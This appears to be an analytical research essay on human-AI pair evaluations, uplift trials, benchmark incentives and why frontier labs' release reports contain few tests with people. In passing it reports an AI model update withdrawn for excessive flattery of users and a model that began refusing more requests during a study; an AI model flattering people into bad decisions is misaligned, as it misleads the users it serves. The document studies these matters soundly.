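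It is much less clear that benchmarks determine whether AI systems replace people or assist them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to the jobs people do. According to its project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, agent benchmarks focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. AI agents are unusually good at programming, which fits the argument that benchmarks steer development. But programs are easy to check automatically, and software companies will pay for help with them. Either fact could explain both the benchmarks' focus on programming and the agents' skill at it.

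Brynjolfsson's own account of the incentives also implies that a new benchmark could have only a limited effect. If businesses automate because wages are their largest cost and the tax system favours machines, a new benchmark would not change either of those reasons.

Haupt has since worked on a formal model of steering. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a contract between a designer, who chooses how much each item counts, and a laboratory, which decides how much to invest. With one item, the best weight is:

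v = w × x ÷ (x + rs)

Here *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily the laboratory can improve on it, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is how strongly the laboratory dislikes risk. If *x* and *r* are both 1, an item with noise of 0.25 should get a weight equal to 80% of its social value, and one with noise of 3 should get a weight equal to 25%.

The model assumes that laboratories respond to benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that they do. But it suggests a problem for pair evaluations, whose scores vary with the people who take part. If this variation makes the scores noisy, a laboratory has less reason to invest in improving them, however valuable the skill is.

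### Is assistance a separate skill?

Steering towards assistance matters only if models that perform better on their own aren't necessarily better assistants. The evidence on this is mixed. Models with higher benchmark scores helped programmers more in RealHumanEval, but those scores barely predicted programmers' choices in Copilot Arena.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do a task well also give good advice on it, using seven realistic work tasks. Each model either did the task itself or wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did it. A panel of language models compared the results without knowing how each was produced. Models' rankings at doing the tasks and at advising were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the task was not the best adviser. On three of the seven, the weaker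 model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models.

This supports the idea that advising is a separate skill, but the "worker" in *CentaurBench* is a language model. Simulated customers behave quite differently from real ones, and simulated workers may too. A person might ignore bad advice that a weak model follows, or skip good advice because it is too long.

### When the pair's score rises because the model does everything

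Suppose a new model raises a pair's score from 75 to 90. The model may have asked good questions and explained its reasoning, or the person may have pasted in the task and submitted whatever came back. The score and the uplift are the same in both cases, so a laboratory could win a leaderboard for pairs by building the model that best replaces the person.

Synergy would show this, because it falls to zero if the model also scores 90 alone. But synergy would be a bad target. A model that scores 60 alone and 80 with a person has a synergy of +20, while one that scores 90 both times has none, although its users get better results. A laboratory could also raise synergy by making its model worse at working alone.

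Kulveit and colleagues' other measures are more useful here, including how often people accept or overrule the AI correctly. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and ten are wrong. Someone who accepts them all gets 90 right, while someone who overrules seven of the wrong ones and three of the right ones gets 94. Evaluators should report how often people accept right recommendations as well as how often they overrule wrong ones, because a person could catch every error by rejecting everything. They may also have to plant errors, since a model that is wrong once in a thousand times gives people almost nothing to catch.

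Centaur evaluations could also measure whether people keep or improve their own skills. In the GitHub benchmark, participants would solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after the session. People often improve with practice, so researchers should compare the change in their performance with that of participants who worked without AI throughout. A single session can show whether someone learned something, but detecting the loss of a skill would probably take months.

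The way a model helps people can greatly affect the quality of their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts. When the model did most of the writing, experts did worse, because they stayed too close to its text.

A person's sense of control is the easiest of these to measure, since it only takes a questionnaire, but it is also the most prone to error. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, and users may similarly feel in control because they have a "reject" button, even if they never press it. It would help to check whether people who want different things get different results.

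These measures won't influence anyone if the leaderboard ranks models only by the pair's score. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that developers need to know that a signal from usage logs measures what they think it does before they train a model to do well on it.

### The case for testing models alone

Some questions about risk concern what AI can do without human help, such as how far AI agents could speed up AI research. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. In its first example, making the small language model NanoGPT train faster, each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Finding the horizon requires separate cost curves for people and agents, because a single score for both together would not show where the curves cross.

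Kulveit and colleagues agree that such tests are necessary and keep them as their first tier. Their example is the self-driving car, which needs thorough testing by itself even though operators monitor it and it shares the road with human drivers. They object only to treating the solo score as the only result worth having. This is a good answer, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much effort each kind of test deserves.

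Another objection is that people often want to hand over a whole task. *JobBench* tests agents on work that professionals say they want to delegate, and Haupt and colleagues accept that workers would like AI to take over some tedious tasks. For example, a bookkeeper who wants to stop doing data entry does not benefit from a model that keeps involving them in it.

It is unclear how quickly people are moving towards delegation. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report that classified 52% of tasks as augmenting people's work, up from 47% in 2025. But an automatic classifier produced those figures, they cover only one company's users, and agents have improved a lot since. The asynchronous condition in the GitHub benchmark partly answers the objection about delegation, because it tests delegation followed by review.

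### If people add nothing

A more radical objection is that pair evaluations will soon have nothing to measure. *Cyborg evals* recounts that in chess, the best programs and the best players were about equal in 1997, and programs were ahead by 2005. Teams of a person and a program were better still from 2005 to 2007. People dispute whether these teams kept any advantage between 2010 and 2017, but the teams have had none since.

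Other kinds of work may follow the same course, and faster. The biologists who wrote virus protocols with Claude Mythos Preview did no better than the model working alone as an agent. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* notes that researchers have yet to identify the tasks where human judgement adds something to frontier models. On its 1,886 test items, even GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, outperformed "naïve humans". If the person no longer adds anything, evaluating the pair measures only the model, more slowly and at greater expense than testing the model alone.

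Kulveit and colleagues answer six objections, including cost and the variability of human participants, but not this one. Their closest reply is that the direction of technology depends on incentives, so a field that rewards only what AI does alone will help make people unnecessary. Brynjolfsson would add that people and machines can do far more together than people can alone, and that new kinds of work have replaced old ones before.

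Neither reply shows that people will stay useful. Better incentives might delay the point at which a model no longer benefits from a human partner, but they can't guarantee that it never comes. New work keeps people useful only if they do it better than the models do, or if someone prefers to have a person do it.

Still, the objection is a reason to run the comparison, which would show when people stop contributing. *Cyborg evals* suggests tracking the gap between a model alone and the same model with a person, and using the trend to forecast full automation of a field. The four-condition benchmark would supply this data for software.

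The objection also applies mainly to work that can be done without the person, such as a programming project. In a medical consultation, the patient still has to describe the right symptoms, understand the advice and decide whether to call an ambulance, however accurate the model is.

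## Why release reports contain so few tests with people

Kulveit and colleagues ask developers to publish how well people work with a model alongside its solo scores. In autumn 2026, the leading laboratories published many solo scores but almost no results on how well people work with their models.

### Counting the tests

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest public model, lists 14 tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September announcement, has 40 rows of results. Six rows concern alignment, such as whether the model stays within the limits a user sets, and the other 34 concern what the model can do.

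Coverage of two November releases gives shorter, partial lists of tests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists six from OpenAI's announcement. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists six that Google cited.

| Release | Capability tests counted | People use the model | People judge its work |
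| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0 | None stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 6 | 0 | None stated |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6 | 1 | None stated |

Agent Arena, where visitors bring their own tasks, is the only test with users. Neon came second on it for steerability. The Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, is the only one with judges. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on it. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the index in 2025, human evaluators decided whether a client would accept the finished work. Anthropic doesn't say on its page whether they still do.

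People wrote most of these tests, as they did nearly every benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam, which both Anthropic and OpenAI list, is the clearest case of human-in-the-loop collection. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, compares models with people. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this result doesn't show what a person and the model could do together.

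None of the rows is a test with a simulated user, though an average may include one. OpenAI's tables include the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and the version launched in January 2026 included *τ²-Bench*'s telephone-support tasks. Google's model cards describe evaluation much as its rivals do. The card for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers to benchmarks for reasoning, coding, tool use and similar skills.

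The companies do claim that their models work well with people. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and that it keeps track of the original request when the user adds requirements. OpenAI gives examples and quotes a customer at the trading firm Jane Street who says the model's code needs less iteration. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found that the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. Laboratories evidently think customers care about these qualities, but none of the tests counted above scores them directly, except perhaps Agent Arena's measure of steerability.

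### GDPval and its automated version

GDPval, a capability test that OpenAI released in September 2025, relies on human judgement. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and require work products such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. According to Dataconomy, experienced professionals compared the models' output with work by human experts without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o scored 13.7%.

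GDPval is a model-alone evaluation because nobody works with the model during the task. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and said it planned to cover interactive workflows in later tests.

OpenAI also estimated how much time an expert could save by using a model. In one version of the calculation, the expert asks for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

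expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − model's success rate) × expert's time alone

In an invented example, the expert needs 400 minutes alone, the model needs 5 minutes to produce a draft, and the expert needs 110 minutes to review it. If 40% of drafts are good enough and the expert redoes the rest alone, the expected time is 5 + 110 + (0.6 × 400) = 355 minutes, a saving of 11%. If only 20% are good enough, the expected time rises to 435 minutes, and the expert would be faster working alone. Someone who compared only the model's 5 minutes with the expert's 400 would conclude that AI does the job 80 times as fast.

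This correction is sensible, but it doesn't measure anyone using a model. It assumes that the expert always recognises a bad draft, which the results from Penda's clinical officers and METR's developers give good reason to doubt. It also assumes that a bad draft saves no time, which would understate the model's benefit rather than overstate it.

OpenAI published human-graded GDPval results when it announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so a laboratory can get professionals to judge a new model before release. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra have no GDPval row. Many comparisons between companies' models now use GDPval-AA, a variant run by Artificial Analysis in which a language model, Gemini 3 Pro at launch, chooses between two models' outputs. Artificial Analysis converts these choices into scores on the same kind of scale as Arena's. Claude Fable 5 scored 1932 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1890,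 according to Digital Applied (2026), so Fable 5 should win about 56% of comparisons between them.

GDPval-AA no longer uses professionals to judge the work, or their own work as the standard. A higher score means that the automated judge rated one model's output above another's, not that the output is as good as an expert's. Replacing the human judges may matter less than it seems. In OpenAI's original study, its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

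*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 led on GDPval-AA and on *τ²-Bench*'s telephone tasks, but neither test is in the Fable 5.2 table. That table includes AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test of office work, with two scores for each model. Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the scoring rubric (66.1% against 61.2%) but loses to it on the comparative scale (1785 against 1800), so the grading method can decide which model comes first even in a test without people.

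### Reasons on record

Laboratories have said little about why they leave people out of their tests. Anthropic allows itself to omit uplift trials partly because they are expensive. No laboratory seems to have explained why its capability tables contain no ordinary pair evaluations, so most explanations are inferences from which tests laboratories report and which they omit.

The best record of the practical difficulties is *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at RAND. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. They discussed 16 trials in total, of which 15 were randomised and six were mainly about biology.

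Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although Paskov and colleagues tried several times to recruit more. They think companies were constrained in what they could disclose rather than uninterested, which is plausible. But with only one such interviewee, the interviews are much better evidence about how hard it is to run trials than about how laboratories decide what to publish.

### Speed

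Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The Gemini section of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has 16 cards that the company published or updated between 19 February and 5 November 2026, about one every two and a half weeks. The practical work alone in Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks. Google might replace a model several times before such a trial ended.

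But many tests with people are much quicker than this. Each participant in METR's comparison of two Claude models worked for eight hours, and a ChatBench session was shorter. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2's scores on AA-3D, a test in which people grade interactive 3D scenes, on the day OpenAI released the models. Laboratories could finish such tests sooner than outsiders because they have their models first.

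Laboratories also needn't test every release with people. Neon scored only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, and few people would expect a new trial for that. The speed of releases is therefore a good explanation for why most release reports contain no long trials, but it doesn't explain well why nearly all of them lack short ones.

### How many people a trial needs

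Suppose 50% of people complete a task with an old model and 55% would complete it with a new one. A laboratory gives each model to a separate group, and each person does one task. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, or a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The required sample size is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group.

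The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 participants, split into two groups of 55, can reliably detect a rise from 50% to 75%, but it has less than a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by giving each person several tasks. Ten tasks done by one person are less informative than one task done by each of ten people, because a skilled person tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between a person's results on different tasks is 0.2, giving each person ten tasks reduces the number of people needed to (1 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 10, or 28% of the number needed with one task each. More tasks can't reduce it below 20%.

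Having everyone use both models helps more, because a person's general skill then raises both scores and cancels out in the comparison. METR's first developer trial used this idea to get a result from 16 people. The last column below assumes that each task takes a programmer two hours, at the $150 an hour METR paid.

| Design | People | Tasks attempted | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups, one task each | 3,120 | 3,120 | $0.94 million |
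| Two groups, ten tasks each | 870 | 8,700 | $2.6 million |
| One group, five tasks with each model | 250 | 2,500 | $0.75 million |

Repeated tasks make recruitment easier, but they don't necessarily save money. The second design needs far fewer people than the first but costs almost three times as much. The third is the cheapest, but it works only if the better model helps most people by a similar amount and if using one model doesn't change how they use the other. It also needs a wide range of tasks, or the result will apply only to the few that the researchers chose.

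The same statistics apply to models working alone, so a benchmark of 100 questions can't reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 55% one. But running a model more times is cheap. Neon costs an average of $6.44 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, so 1,560 attempts would cost about $10,000.

Cost and noise therefore explain much of why laboratories don't use skilled professionals to compare each model with the last. The differences between successive models are small, and detecting them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per comparison in pay alone. But cost and noise don't explain the lack of cheaper tests. At ChatBench's basic rate of $5 a person, even the first design would cost $15,600 before fees, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

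Comparing a model with no AI, or with a much older model, also requires far fewer people, because the effect may be much larger. People using GPT-4o improved by 32 percentage points on ChatBench's high school mathematics questions. Laboratories can therefore still measure whether a model helps people at all, even though noise makes pair evaluations unsuitable for ranking two nearly equal models.

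### Problems during a trial

The interviewees described several problems that a larger sample would not solve, including that a model can change during a study. Researchers preparing a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed, and they could no longer get the earlier version. The groups remain comparable if such an update reaches everyone at once, but the result is then an average across different versions of the model. If the update reaches only some participants, the comparison may be unfair.

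This difficulty is worse for outside researchers than for laboratories, which control their own models and can keep a version fixed throughout a trial. It therefore explains little about what laboratories choose to report.

People in the control group may also use AI secretly. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who don't receive the drug usually can't get it. Participants who use the model may share what they learned from it with friends in the control group. Both problems make the model look less useful than it is. A laboratory can avoid some of this by comparing two of its own models, especially if the newer one isn't public yet. It then doesn't need to find people willing to work without AI.

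Users' skill also changes. The interviewee from an AI company said that a complete novice might show little uplift, but could succeed at the same task after six months of learning about the tools. A trial can therefore underestimate what people will later be able to do with a model, even if nobody alters it. This is especially important for safety, where the usual worry is what people could eventually do with a released model.

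Researchers also cannot hide from participants whether they have an AI assistant. Someone who expects help may try harder, or may stop checking. Paskov and colleagues point out that this effect is a flaw in a study meant to isolate the model's ability, but arguably part of the result when studying what happens when people use AI.

### Comparison with rivals

The Fable 5.2 table compares the model with two other Claude models, GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Carbon. To make the same comparison, a pair evaluation would need participants for all five models, or earlier results from similar people. One interviewee described reviewers asking why a study hadn't tried another model, as if the researchers could easily run it again.

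Results from different trials are also hard to compare. One control group may have a search engine, another a human expert, and a third an ordinary code editor with autocomplete, so a 20-point uplift means something different in each trial.

Still, the laboratories' tables already contain many empty cells and imperfect comparisons. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test in the Fable 5.2 table, each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 in Anthropic's table and 64.6% in OpenAI's. OpenAI itself calculated Claude's scores on HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

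Laboratories are therefore willing to publish comparisons that need a footnote, and they could publish an evaluation of people working with only the laboratory's own models, comparing two of them. The difficulty of comparing such results with other laboratories' is a better reason for readers to be cautious about them than for laboratories to withhold them.

### Confidentiality and training

Nine of the 16 trials the interviewees discussed were published and four were under review. The other three were not expected to be published, because of security or commercial concerns. Published results can also lack essential details. One interviewee said it was often hard to tell from a model card whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether they sat an exam or wrote a plan.

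The good reasons for withholding the details of a biological weapons exercise don't apply to a trial about spreadsheets or crosswords. A company might still keep an ordinary trial private because the result was embarrassing or would help a competitor, but no published evidence shows how often this happens.

Another reason is that trials with people are of little use in training. While building a model, developers compare many versions and need scores quickly. Testing 20 versions with 1,560 people each would mean recruiting 31,200 people. A program that runs the code a model writes, or a language model that checks replies against a list of criteria, can score every version overnight. Once a laboratory has used an automated test throughout development, adding the final score to the announcement takes almost no extra work.

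This explanation fits the cases well, but it is an inference, since no laboratory has given it as a reason. It would help explain the appeal of HealthBench, which a model grades automatically, and of Arena, which gives developers a score and real prompts they can train on.

### What customers and the law ask for

Recent announcements mostly describe work that customers hand over to AI. OpenAI tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence", and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work on ambiguous problems for days. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI emphasised that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

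A customer who wants to delegate a whole task mostly needs to know the AI's solo score and price, although these leave out the time someone spends writing the instructions and checking the result. Laboratories may also emphasise delegation because that is what their tests can measure, so their announcements don't prove that customers care about nothing else. But there is little sign of customers publicly demanding uplift scores, and a large company can run its own trial with its own staff.

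Tests with people are scarce in release reports but not in research as a whole, and interest in them is growing outside the laboratories. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Wani, 2026), published by the Center for Global Development, reports that randomised trials of AI are on the rise and likely to become more common.

Regulation mainly concerns safety. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

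The most specific guidance is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists human uplift studies among the methods a developer can use to assess severe risks, alongside benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations. Neither the Code nor the two state laws specifically requires a trial with people. They also don't require developers to assess whether a model helps ordinary users do better work, so a laboratory can comply without testing this with people.

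The Code gives uplift trials some official standing, but it can't be why laboratories began to report them, because Anthropic published its trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before the Code appeared.

### What laboratories measure elsewhere

Laboratories know much more about their users than their capability tables show. They can give a new version of a chatbot to a random share of users and compare their behavior with that of the other users. With millions of users, such an experiment can detect differences far smaller than five points, and recruitment costs almost nothing.

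OpenAI described one of these experiments in its account of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Automated tests looked good, and users in the experiment seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering.

This shows that a test with people can influence a release without appearing in the release report. It also shows the limits of the usual measures. A company can easily record whether users click a thumbs-up or come back the next day, but it rarely finds out whether the advice worked. An answer that flatters someone into a bad decision may still earn a thumbs-up and a return visit.

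The Anthropic Economic Index is a public source of usage data. It uses automatic classifiers to sort conversations with Claude by occupational task and to estimate whether people are handing a task over or working through it with the model. OpenAI has published a similar study of how people use ChatGPT.

Usage data can show which tasks people bring to a model and how this changes over time. It can't show uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model, because nobody knows how the same people would have done without it. If the share of conversations about tax returns doubled, the data would look the same whether people were filing better returns or making mistakes that an accountant would have caught.

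Laboratories could measure real outcomes in their experiments. For example, they could randomly assign each volunteer one of two models for a month, then have independent reviewers check the work the volunteers chose to submit. OpenAI's support for the Penda trials shows that a laboratory will sometimes help measure outcomes, though not necessarily for a release report.

### Why Arena and uplift trials got through

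The tests that laboratories report have something in common that is easiest to see when they are set beside the others:

| Test | What people do | New people for each model? | Place in release reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Write questions | No | Capability tables |
| HealthBench | Write grading criteria | No | Capability tables |
| GDPval | Judge the work | Yes | OpenAI, for a time |
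| Arena | Chat and vote | Yes, unpaid | Cited by several laboratories |
| Uplift trials | Attempt the task | Yes | Some safety sections |
| HALIE, CheckMate, ChatBench | Work with the model | Yes | Absent from the lists counted here |

Most of the human work in laboratories' capability tables is done only once. An expert's question or a doctor's criterion can test any number of later models. But when a user corrects a model's mistake, the correction applies only to that conversation, and testing the next model requires a new user. This is probably the most important difference between the two kinds of test, and it explains both the cost and the delay of testing with people.

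Arena also needs new votes for every model, but unpaid visitors supply them, and the scores put rival models on one scale. It therefore solves almost every practical problem, but it does so by measuring which answers people prefer instead of the results they get.

Uplift trials have none of these advantages. They are slow, expensive and small, and their results are hard to compare between laboratories. Release reports include them because a decision can depend on them. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, is defined by what people with basic training could do with the model's help. OpenAI similarly groups the capability tests in its GPT-6.2 system card by the risk threshold they inform, with a separate heading for additional assessments.

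Such a trial can also be smaller than one meant to rank two models, because it is designed to detect a large effect, such as the one Anthropic found with Opus 4. The laboratory doesn't need scores for rival models, since it is only deciding how to protect its own.

One of Anthropic's rules supports this explanation, because it lets the company leave out trials that are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. No comparable decision depends on whether a new model helps an accountant or a patient more than the old one did. If a large customer refused to buy a model without evidence on that question, or a regulator required such evidence for medical chatbots, laboratories would probably pay for at least the cheaper trials.

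### Proposed remedies

The interviewees' proposals address some of these obstacles better than others. Shared libraries of tasks would spare each team from designing its own and make results easier to compare. Standard control conditions, such as an agreed set of tools for academic research, would also make comparison easier. Several organisations would have to cooperate on both, and each may prefer to let the others pay for them.

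Developers could guarantee outside researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Researchers could protect sensitive details by publishing a general account and giving fuller information to a smaller group with a reason to see it. This approach seems particularly useful for model cards, where even stating the time limit and describing the participants would answer basic questions.

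Other, more practical suggestions include giving control participants laptops that block AI services, keeping the groups apart, and letting people admit to cheating afterwards without losing their pay, so that researchers can exclude their data. Researchers can also measure everyone's skill with AI beforehand and balance the groups. AI agents could try out the tasks first to find badly worded instructions, though Paskov and colleagues see this as an addition to human participants, not a replacement.

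*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns advice of this kind into a common standard. Its five principles and 33 guidelines draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Each guideline comes with a reason, instructions and supporting evidence. The guidelines can help researchers plan trials and readers judge them. Better standards would make published trials more trustworthy, but they wouldn't give laboratories a new reason to run them.

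The proposal that best suits laboratories is to learn from staged releases. One interviewee observed that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, so they could use the order in which people get it as an experiment, at little extra cost. This works if the order depends on something like server capacity in each region rather than on who is most eager or skilled.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying users. If it chose the first organisations because they were enthusiastic or technically advanced, it could learn little about the model by comparing them with the rest. A few days would also be too short to measure much beyond first impressions. To learn more, OpenAI would have to choose some of the early users at random, make the others wait a few weeks, and decide in advance how to measure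 both groups' work.
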